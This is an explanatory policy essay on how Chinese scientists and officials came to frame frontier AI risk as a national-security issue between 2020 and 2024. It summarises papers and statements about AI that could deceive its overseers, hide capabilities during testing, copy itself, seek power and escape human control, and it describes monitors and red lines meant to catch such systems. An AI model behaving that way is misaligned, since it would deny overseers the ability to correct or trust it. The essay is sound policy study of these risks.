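# How Chinese advocates of frontier AI safety have used the language of national security

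## What national security means in Chinese policy, and why AI risk can fit inside it

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The main concerns are loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm, for example by making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mounting a large cyberattack. Since about 2020, some Chinese scientists, scholars and policy institutes have publicly urged action on these dangers. At first they mostly used the language of science and ethics. Some later began to describe the same dangers as threats to national security, most openly from the end of 2024.

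The change of vocabulary matters because national security in China is a legal and political category, backed by dozens of laws, a Party commission and a ministry. Over the same years, frontier risk also began to appear in official texts, above all in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. The national cybersecurity standards committee has issued these non-binding documents each September since 2024. It is hard to establish whether the advocates' language contributed to the change in official texts, because officials had their own security worries about AI, many of them about foreign technology, online speech and social order.

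### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for what English divides into safety and security. The government's own translators sometimes use both English words in one sentence. In May 2025 the government published a bilingual white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, whose preface defines national security partly as 以人民安全为宗旨、以政治安全为根本. The phrase uses *anquan* twice, but the official English is "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". The Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History* translates the first *anquan* as security too, giving "the people's security". Elsewhere in the white paper, the official translation uses both words for AI, translating a single *anquan* after a list of networks, data and AI as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security".

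With AI, the ambiguity extends to which risks are meant. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that "AI *anquan*" can mean the extreme risks that English speakers discuss as AI safety, the cybersecurity of models, or content security, which is the control of politically or socially prohibited material. An older think-tank paper appeared in English as an "AI Security White Paper" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019), but its discussion of security starts with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, names that an English reader would expect under "safety".

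Some observers think foreigners read too much into China's use of the term "AI safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined standards released in March 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. The standards require developers of generative AI to guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. On this reading, official "AI safety" puts political security first, and it is too early to speak of an agenda shared by China and the West.

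*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) supports this with broader evidence, mapping which terms occur close together in AI policy texts of 2023 to 2025 from China, the United States and the European Union. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more links to other terms than any other word, including "artificial intelligence", and was closest to "stability". "Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts and to "robustness" in the American ones. But the most influential terms in the Chinese network were "generated content" and "labelling", so rules about AI-made content probably had a large effect on the result. It is better evidence of the regulation China already had than of what officials thought about newer dangers.

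The ambiguity of "security" makes it easier to raise frontier AI risk in Beijing, but also easier to be misunderstood. A scientist worried about runaway AI can express that worry in a term the state already favours, but an official who agrees with every sentence may be thinking of censorship.

### The holistic national security concept

Xi Jinping set out China's national security doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission, which he chairs. The doctrine's Chinese name, *zongti guojia anquan guan*, is translated in several ways, including "holistic approach to national security" and "overall national security outlook". "Holistic" refers to the doctrine's breadth. The 2025 white paper lists twenty domains, from politics, the military and territory to food, finance, the deep sea and the polar regions. Artificial intelligence and data come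 last on the list, and the government says the scope will change as the country develops.

The people's safety is the stated purpose of national security, but political security is its "lifeline" and ranks first among the domains. The white paper defines political security as the security of state power and the political system, above all the Communist Party's governing status. It also instructs officials to stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. Almost any large danger could fall under that instruction, since a large enough disaster would disrupt public order and so weaken confidence in the Party. But putting political security first also gives a ministry with limited staff reason to deal with chatbots that discuss Taiwan, a familiar problem, before ones that resist shutdown.

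An April 2024 article by Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), gives a fair picture of where AI stood in this order. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, published in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Chen told officials to consider every risk that might affect national security, and listed AI, along with biology and data, as a "non-traditional" risk to control. Chen then gave the security agencies five struggles to wage, against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. The list did not include AI accidents, and Chen also wanted the agencies to develop advanced algorithms for their own use.

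The same article describes the laws and official duties that apply to dangers classed as national security matters. The National Security Law of 2015 sits above more than 20 specialised security statutes, including those on cybersecurity, data and biosecurity, and over 110 other laws and regulations contain national security provisions. Party committees are formally responsible for national security. AI is already on the list of national security domains, so advocates need only show that loss of control or AI-assisted weapons belong among the AI dangers that the state has accepted a duty to manage.

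The doctrine also requires officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", which means planning for the worst case, and to give priority to systemic risks that could derail national rejuvenation. AI risk fits this approach because nobody can state its probability but the harm would be enormous. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, makes the connection directly in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance", 2025). Weng asks what an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident would require of the state, and criticises earlier scholarship for treating AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng's remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundant safeguards.

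The Party, however, requires officials in every domain to balance development and security, which the white paper compares to the wings of a bird or the wheels of a cart. The government also denies that it seeks "absolute security" and rejects what it calls over-securitization, so a proposal to halt an industry for the sake of safety starts at a disadvantage. Arcesati, commenting on translated Chinese texts in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes security and development as aims that both reinforce each other and compete.

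### Two standing formulas

Chinese officials and scholars often argue through set phrases. One that comes up constantly in debates over AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*), which Xi used in a 2018 speech to describe what the country should ensure AI is. Sheehan argues from the context that for years the phrase referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and had little to do with whether the systems themselves would behave safely. Readers from the AI safety field can therefore mistake it for a demand that humans stay in control of machines. The 2025 white paper still uses "controllable" in the older sense when discussing supply chains, where *zizhu kekong*, literally "autonomous and controllable", means that China can make the goods itself. The official English translation is "self-reliant".

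The formula is still useful to advocates. It comes from Xi, so no official can object to it, and its wording does not exclude the technical meaning. An expert committee attached to the science ministry had already included "safe and controllable" among its eight principles for AI governance in 2019. But a ministry can also satisfy the formula by buying domestic chips, so "controllable" helps the case for frontier safety only when someone specifies who must control what.

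The second formula, 不发展是最大的不安全, is blunter. Sheehan translates it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"; the white paper's official English, "stagnation leads to insecurity", is milder than the Chinese. Sheehan reports that scholars and policy advisers often invoke it when they discuss AI. The formula makes delay itself a security risk, so anyone who proposes slowing a model's release or restricting a line of research has to answer the charge that this would leave China weaker. That charge is serious while the leadership fears falling further behind the United States, though its weight seems to vary. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that Chinese AI policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the country judged its own technological and economic position.

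Advocates have usually argued within the formula. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) defended two international appeals, one for a pause in giant AI experiments and one on the risk of extinction, on the ground that controlling safety risks keeps development steady and healthy. Advocates can cite the white paper in support, since it also calls security the prerequisite of high-quality development. A few go further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority in any work on superintelligence. China Daily excerpted the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the heading "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

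### Who is persuading whom

Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which a community comes to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies special measures, whether or not the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the decisive step is the "securitizing move", in which a political actor presents something as a danger to the existence of a thing the community values, called the referent object. Writers on frontier risk often name humanity as a whole as the referent object, whereas Xi's doctrine puts the Party's rule and the Chinese state at the centre. The two can be reconciled, since Chinese security speech has not been limited to the Party and the state. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* traces its use for objects as large as humanity, civilization and nature, including in the campaigns against nuclear weapons.

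The best-known application of securitization theory to Chinese AI policy is Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), whose argument is unrelated to Zeng Yi's. Jinghan Zeng studied official discourse and concluded that the central government was turning AI into a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the regime's concern for its own security made this language persuasive, and great-power rivalry added to both. He also argued that security language could push China toward an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would hurt its AI industry and its hopes of leading the field.

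Later work supports and extends this account. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the chatbot's success raised fears in China of losing the technological race and of threats to ideology and the regime. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, treat AI as part of what they call the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science policy, which they date from 2012 to the present. In these accounts, the state is the one warning of threats, and the threats are foreign rivals, falling behind in technology and political disorder.

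Scientists who tell ministries that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger the country are instead addressing the people with the power to act, and the danger they describe is one that China's own laboratories could create. They also ask for less than speakers do in the classic theory. Because national security in China already covers food and the polar regions, adding a new threat brings few emergency powers, but it can bring a responsible agency, a monitoring system and a line in the next plan. Still, the two kinds of persuasion are hard for outsiders to tell apart. The government has spent years calling AI a security matter, and a scholar who adopts its vocabulary may be trying to change officials' minds or merely showing loyalty to what they have already decided.

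### Which texts carry weight, and who writes them

A statement about losing control of AI carries more political weight in a Party decision than in an appendix from a standards committee. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from top-level directives through binding regulation down to voluntary standards. Ng counts the documents of the Party's plenary meetings among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The texts below appear roughly in descending order of political weight.

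| Kind of text | Usual issuer | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Sets the direction for the whole state | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping | Signals priorities; ministries work out the details | Xi's 2018 speech on AI |
| Law | National People's Congress | Binds agencies, companies and citizens | National Security Law, 2015 |
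| Plan | State Council | Sets goals and timetables for government | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
| Ministry rule | CAC, often with other ministries | Binds companies | Rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021 |
| Standard | Standards committees | Voluntary in form; regulators may rely on it | Security requirements for generative AI |
| Non-binding framework | Cybersecurity standards committee | Offers guidance and a shared list of risks | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 |

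A Party decision carries political weight but gives a company no test to run, while a CAC rule has legal force and can keep the company's product off the market. The lower levels overlap, because developers must file their models with the CAC and assess them against criteria from the standards committee. Near the top, the setting of a speech matters as well as its content. Politburo study sessions bring together the Party's 24 most senior officials, and Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China treats them as important signals of top priorities. The Politburo held a session on AI in 2018 and did not hold another on the subject until April 2025.

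A small number of organisations write these texts or try to influence them:

- The CAC led the drafting of China's first binding AI rules, whose main aim was content security.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance and issues the AI Safety Governance Frameworks.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy and has an expert committee on AI governance.
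- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, with engineers and policy analysts who have worked closely with the CAC.
- The MSS is the civilian intelligence and security service.
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank with close ties to the security authorities.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. It began work in February 2025.
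- Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on frontier safety and reports on Chinese developments in English.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how experts' ideas become rules. Working backwards from the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, Sheehan describes a "policy funnel". A change such as the arrival of ChatGPT creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, companies and journalists then argue about remedies, and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into text. Ideas move back and forth between these stages, and as of 2023 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing the details of AI rules himself.

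The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) needs outside experts to help draft its rules. When its staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly showed little understanding of the technology. The agency often draws on specialists from think tanks under the industry and science ministries, then recruits other ministries as co-signatories. Academics also fill the government's advisory bodies, and one computer scientist, Gao Wen, led a Politburo study session on AI. Academics have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, partly because Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate.

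Outsiders have changed the content and wording of rules this way. After academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms imposed on food-delivery workers, the 2021 regulation came to include protections for workers, though it had started from worries about online news. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for the politically toxic "deepfakes", and the CAC used the new term in the title of its 2022 regulation. Regulators can also use existing rules for new purposes. Ng notes that the CAC, which now uses self-assessments for social stability and data security, could also use them to ask developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons.

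None of this guarantees that policymakers will listen to scholars. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academics still debate AI governance intensely, but the government has grown cautious and much of the debate seems to have little effect on policy. The CAC has held back from new binding laws and kept its influence through TC260's frameworks instead. If that is right, these frameworks are the texts most open to new ideas about frontier risk but have the least force.

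A scholar who persuades officials that frontier AI risk is a matter of national security may gain their attention but lose some freedom to disagree with them in public. Sheehan found public debate on AI regulation unusually lively because the subject was technical and new, and because ministries had not yet settled on firm positions. Public debate is far more restricted on politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan.

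## 2020 to 2023: scientists warn in the language of science and ethics

Some Chinese scientists were writing about machines that could surpass people well before ministries showed an interest. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, argued that there was no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain" that could match or exceed the human brain. Huang was hopeful about the result but left open whether people would meet "angels or devils", according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three researchers' views. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, began raising AI safety in public talks around 2020. These scientists addressed their early warnings mostly to other researchers and drew heavily on foreign books.

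### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi and colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering in June 2021. It was one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the subject. The last two of its seven authors were Huang and Gao Wen, the computer scientist who had led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI.

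The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system that can handle all kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas ordinary AI needs a new system for each. It acknowledges that Chinese colleagues disagreed about AGI. Some thought real machine intelligence was still decades away, and one advised against working on AGI at all because of the dangers.

The paper first argues that people can control the first version of an AGI, but that the system may then design the rules for its own further development far more efficiently than people could. Each round of improvement would speed up the next, until the system was far beyond human understanding. To show where the turning point lies, the paper uses an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the height of a landscape stands for how hard each task is for a computer and a rising sea stands for what computers can already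 do. The turning point comes when the water covers the task of designing AI, because computers then take over from people as the developers.

The paper then explains why people might not see the danger in time. A weak AI system does no harm because people can control it. Once it exceeds them in every respect and has something like human consciousness, nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*, the book the paper relies on most. The paper concludes that good behaviour in early tests is poor evidence of how an AGI will behave later, because an AGI can devise its own strategies.

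They conclude that if an intelligence explosion follows, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", in Sheehan's translation. They think people could still avoid this default by setting the right initial conditions for a controlled explosion, and most of the paper is about how to do that.

For the research stage, they recommend work on interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs. They doubt that anyone can inspect a system's values directly, so they propose explicit limits on its individual actions and a separate monitor that interrupts it when its behaviour goes wrong. They also want common standards for model design, training, data and safety.

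For the application stage, the paper says developers should choose the system's motives before it becomes too powerful to correct. It takes four methods from Bostrom: stating rules or goals directly, limiting the system's ambitions, enhancing an agent that already has good motives, and giving the system a procedure for working out its own norms. It acknowledges that a system told to keep people smiling might just stimulate their facial muscles, and that a well-meaning agent might lose its good motives as it became more intelligent. The paper ends by calling for international cooperation and more trained specialists.

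The paper's technical proposals are uneven. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that the paper uses "consciousness" to mean both a human-like way of learning that AGI ought to have and the quality that lets it escape control. The paper also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, then says a paragraph later that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. Sheehan notes that the main claims were familiar abroad, and thinks the paper is notable mainly because of Gao's standing in science and politics. That judgement needs some qualification, since by July 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

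The paper describes a danger to humanity and asks researchers and programmers to deal with it. The Chinese text never uses the phrase "national security", even when it refers to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it calls an "AI *anquan* commission". The English title translates *anquan fengxian* as "security risks", but "safety risks" would be an equally good translation.

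Gao and his co-authors made their case without the vocabulary of state security, although it was readily available to them. The Academy of Engineering paid for their work through a project on AI *anquan* and "independent and controllable" development. Another paper in the same group, Fang Binxing and colleagues' *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Attacks* (2021), treated AI-assisted hacking as a matter of political, economic, social and defence security.

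### Human control as an ethical norm

Three months later, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms for AI, available in English as CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). Six basic norms cover welfare, fairness, privacy, controllability, accountability and ethical education, followed by 18 more specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Under controllability, the committee told them to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

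Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about frontier safety were entering policy discussion. The hint is faint, because the same passage is mostly about users' rights to accept or refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time and to shut the system down. An official could have read the sentence on human control as a promise that customers could always turn the system off. The committee said it had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, and did not mention catastrophe. It also told readers neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks.

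The norms had no penalties or means of enforcement. But the committee gave a formal place in government to some people who later signed international warnings. Its chair was Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, and its members included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The ethics route became stronger in October 2023, when the science ministry and nine other departments completed a trial system of ethics review for science and technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven people. For some kinds of work, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health, the authorities must also arrange an independent expert review before development starts. That category could include some of the systems that worried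 Gao's group. Concordia AI notes that reviews at the research stage are unusual in Chinese regulation, and that their effect would depend largely on how strictly officials enforced them.

### The joint warnings of 2023

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew much more attention to AI safety, and Chinese scientists began to sign international appeals. Huang Tiejun signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023, Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

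On 10 June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the research institute that Huang then headed, held a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as well as Chinese universities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, Yao and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed how countries could cooperate before an arms race over AGI began. Huang told the forum that it would be hard to control something more intelligent than people.

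In August, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences included the worry about loss of control in a model AI law. Their draft would have required a government permit for the riskiest AI products, and applicants would have had to show that they could keep the system controllable. Permit holders would also have had to ensure that a person could step in or take over at any point while the system was running. The draft was unofficial, and Concordia AI did not regard the academy as a major influence on AI policy. Still, it shows that scholars could address loss of control in a Chinese legal text through permit conditions, without arguing that it endangered the state.

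The most prominent statements came in the autumn. Yao, Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi and Zhang Ya-Qin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, wrote a paper on managing AI risks with 20 co-authors. They warned that autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until humans irreversibly lost control, which could lead to human extinction. They wanted governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous capabilities. They also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

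Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin then helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, at Ditchley Park in England. The participants warned in their statement that terrorists could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems "may escape human control altogether". They asked governments to require outside audits and to agree on red lines that a system would be terminated for crossing.

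These demands would have given governments considerable power over AI companies, some of it similar to the registration and security reviews that China already required. But the signatories justified the new powers by citing the danger to humanity. A Chinese advocate could easily have started with the danger of AI helping terrorists build weapons, which any security service would consider its responsibility. The 2023 joint statements mentioned that danger as one part of a global problem for scientists and governments to solve together.

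Their motives are harder to establish. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it plausible that some of them spoke up partly to be counted among the world's far-sighted experts. It rejects the suspicion that the warnings were meant to deceive foreigners, because most of the remarks it examines were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. This reasoning is weaker for the joint statements, which had foreign co-authors and an international audience from the start.

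### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

Zeng Yi came closest to a security argument in July 2023, when the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. He told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He said that people had given a future superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. He asked the Council to set up a working group on near-term and long-term dangers from AI, and to make sure humans kept the final decision on the use of nuclear weapons. He doubted that current generative AI was truly intelligent, so the extinction risk he described concerned later systems.

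Zeng's briefing was a fairly clear securitizing move, but it described a danger to all of humankind and was addressed to foreign diplomats. Zeng did not ask Chinese security agencies to take charge of anything. As a government adviser speaking abroad, he had good reason to choose an aim that no delegation could oppose.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately and used official security language. He called safety a bottom line that countries must uphold, and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He warned that terrorists and extremists could misuse AI. He also linked international work on AI to the Global Security Initiative, Xi's programme for international security, and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony.

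In diplomacy, at least, officials were already treating AI as a security issue before Zeng spoke. China Daily (2023) reports that the foreign ministry's paper on the Global Security Initiative, published in February, called for stronger international governance of AI to prevent security risks. In his speech, Zhang raised human control alongside the older complaint about American power. It is hard to tell how much Zeng and Zhang influenced each other.

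### What the security ministry warned about

At home, officials at the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had other worries. In the summer of 2023 the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI as a tool and called for using it with big data and blockchain against threats to the state, according to the South China Morning Post's *China needs to 'proactively defend' against spies, state security minister says*.

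In September, Chen turned to the dangers of digital technology in "Strengthening National Security Governance in the Digital Era", an article for the CAC's official journal. Chen saw an attack on critical infrastructure as the greatest hidden risk, according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*. Hackers could disrupt transport, throw financial markets into chaos or cut off electricity. Chen also warned of data leaks, disinformation and "cognitive warfare" that uses AI to influence what people think.

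According to The Register's fuller account of the article, Chen expected AI to make it easier to produce "political rumors and harmful information", and devoted much attention to rivalry between great powers. The control he worried about was foreign control over core technologies, including high-end chips and advanced AI. He proposed following the Party line, achieving technical breakthroughs and governing the internet better.

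On 16 November the ministry published a post on the social media platform WeChat entirely about AI. Its title, as translated in Akin's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence". The ministry said that AI might fundamentally change the national security landscape in the near future. Cai, in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023), lists the dangers it named:

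- leaks of sensitive data collected to train AI systems;
- cyberattacks that AI makes easier to aim and to hide;
- "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts training data, for example to cause accidents with smart cars or to spread negative ideas unnoticed;
- economic and social disruption, as machines replace workers or false information causes panic in the markets;
- military uses, including lethal autonomous weapons.

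Of the dangers the ministry listed, autonomous weapons come closest to loss of control, but Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) reports that the ministry worried instead that such weapons could hide who was behind an attack and that AI could make military strikes more precise. Most of the ministry's dangers involved a hostile person or state using AI or stealing from it, while Gao's paper described a danger from the system itself.

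None of these accounts of Chen's article or the ministry's post mentions a warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Reporters would probably have noticed a spy agency discussing that risk, though a news summary can leave out a passing remark. The ministry's list suggests that calling AI a national security matter was not enough to bring frontier risk to officials' attention.

Some academics who wrote about AI and national security had similar priorities. In *A Reshaped World?*, an article on the effects of ChatGPT that CSIS published in translation, scholars at Huaqiao University stressed that leadership in AI would affect global power, standard-setting and control over information.

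People in security circles did occasionally talk about losing control of AI. In August 2023, the Chinese edition of Global Times covered an internet security conference in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕* ("Eleventh Internet Security Conference Opens") (Ma 2023). The article's introduction warned that generative AI could bring devastating disaster to human society if it got out of control. The article then reported one industry leader's concerns about data leaks, false information and algorithmic discrimination.

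### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley

On 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's position on how the world should govern AI, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The initiative gave human control much higher standing by calling on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The science ministry's committee had written almost exactly the same thing in 2021. The wording therefore came from an ethics document, and had been available to officials for two years before the joint scientific statements of autumn 2023.

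The Initiative also proposed a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk, and joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Much of the rest was about the interests of states. It called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, for countries to respect one another's sovereignty over it, and for developing countries to have more say in its governance. China also supported discussions within the United Nations on an international body for AI.

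Two weeks later, Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Chinese government sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, who in the opening session repeated the Initiative's points about human control and developing countries. People from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI also attended. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised risks from frontier AI and supported international research on them.

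Observers disagreed about why China had signed. Concordia AI took it as a sign that China wanted to work with other countries on AI, and in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) described it as part of a growing convergence between the major powers. Concordia AI knows the people involved well, but it also works to promote this kind of cooperation and attended the summit. Sheehan was more cautious. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Chinese officials had often said that they feared exclusion from international rule-making. Signing let China keep taking part in that process whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text.

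Robin Li, chief executive of the technology company Baidu, had expressed both motives in a single speech that May. He called on countries with advanced AI to cooperate to prevent a loss of control. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public mention of that danger by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li also argued that China had to get to the card table before it could influence the rules.

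The government's rules for its own developers are a better guide to its concern, because they imposed a burden. The CAC's measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, did not address loss of control. The new ethics reviews came closer to doing so, but the science ministry was responsible for them, and they had not yet started when Wu spoke at Bletchley.

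## 2024: AI safety is placed under public security, and the first framework appears

In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025). Two months later a group of Chinese and Western scientists drew up their own list of red lines.

### The Beijing red lines

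The group was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had first met at Ditchley Park the previous autumn. It met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as co-host, and 24 people signed the resulting statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists Yao and Xue Lan among the signatories, along with Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and some British government officials. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of large models, also signed.

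In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, including by creating new systems as capable as itself;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
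- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The rule against deception helps regulators enforce the others on the list, because they could not trust their tests of a system that had learned to hide what it could do.

To enforce these lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain threshold of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show, by experiment or mathematical proof, that their systems would stay within the lines. International auditors would check each country's regulations against a global standard, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. That condition would be hard for Beijing to accept, given its insistence on sovereignty over AI.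 The signatories wrote about risks to humanity and did not appeal to any country's national security. Their model was the Cold War cooperation that helped avert a nuclear catastrophe.

On the second day they took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name them or their ministries, and organisers tend to describe their own meetings favourably. Still, some officials had heard directly from scientists about AI that copies itself and seeks power six months before TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, listed both dangers in its first framework.

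### The World AI Conference

In May Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at an international summit in Seoul. In June the chief executive of another start-up, Baichuan, compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction.

The World AI Conference, China's most prominent annual AI gathering, opened in Shanghai on 4 July. Li Qiang gave the opening remarks and the city's Party secretary announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, according to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted a forum on frontier safety there. The declaration called for preventing terrorists from misusing AI and preventing its use for hacking. Of the 107 forums, 15 dealt with safety or governance, compared with 10 of 133 the year before. Many of these probably covered more ordinary topics than loss of control, so the count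 is a rough measure of interest in frontier risk.

The scientists on stage disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Yao proposed pursuing "provably safe AGI". Zhou Bowen, making a public debut as director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, also asked for more attention to safety. Sheehan understood both to be arguing for an urgent rebalancing of research, while Concordia AI describes Zhou more mildly as wanting capabilities and safety to advance together. Gao Wen, whose 2021 paper had warned of an intelligence explosion, now considered AGI a distant possibility. Officials could cite Yao as a reason to act or Gao, whose connection to the Politburo was better known, as a reason to wait.

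Shanghai AI Lab and a group of influential policy advisers also released a report at the conference on AI safety as "global public goods". In economics, a public good is something that many people can use without using it up, such as a lighthouse, and private companies tend to supply too little of it. The lab and the advisers applied this idea to the results of safety research, such as risk assessment tools and libraries of shared resources, and asked governments to pay for them and distribute them widely through international networks of safety institutions.

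This argument for government support differed from calling AI a threat to the state. A public good becomes more useful as more countries share it, but security agencies usually want to restrict access to whatever they consider sensitive. Sharing and secrecy would conflict for some safety tools. A thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, for example, requires questions and answers that few governments would want to publish.

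### The Third Plenum clause

From 15 to 18 July, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that takes place about once every five years to set the country's economic and social policy. The resulting *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), one of the Party's most authoritative kinds of document, covers reforms across the whole state. A single clause calls for establishing a system of AI safety oversight (建立人工智能安全监管制度).

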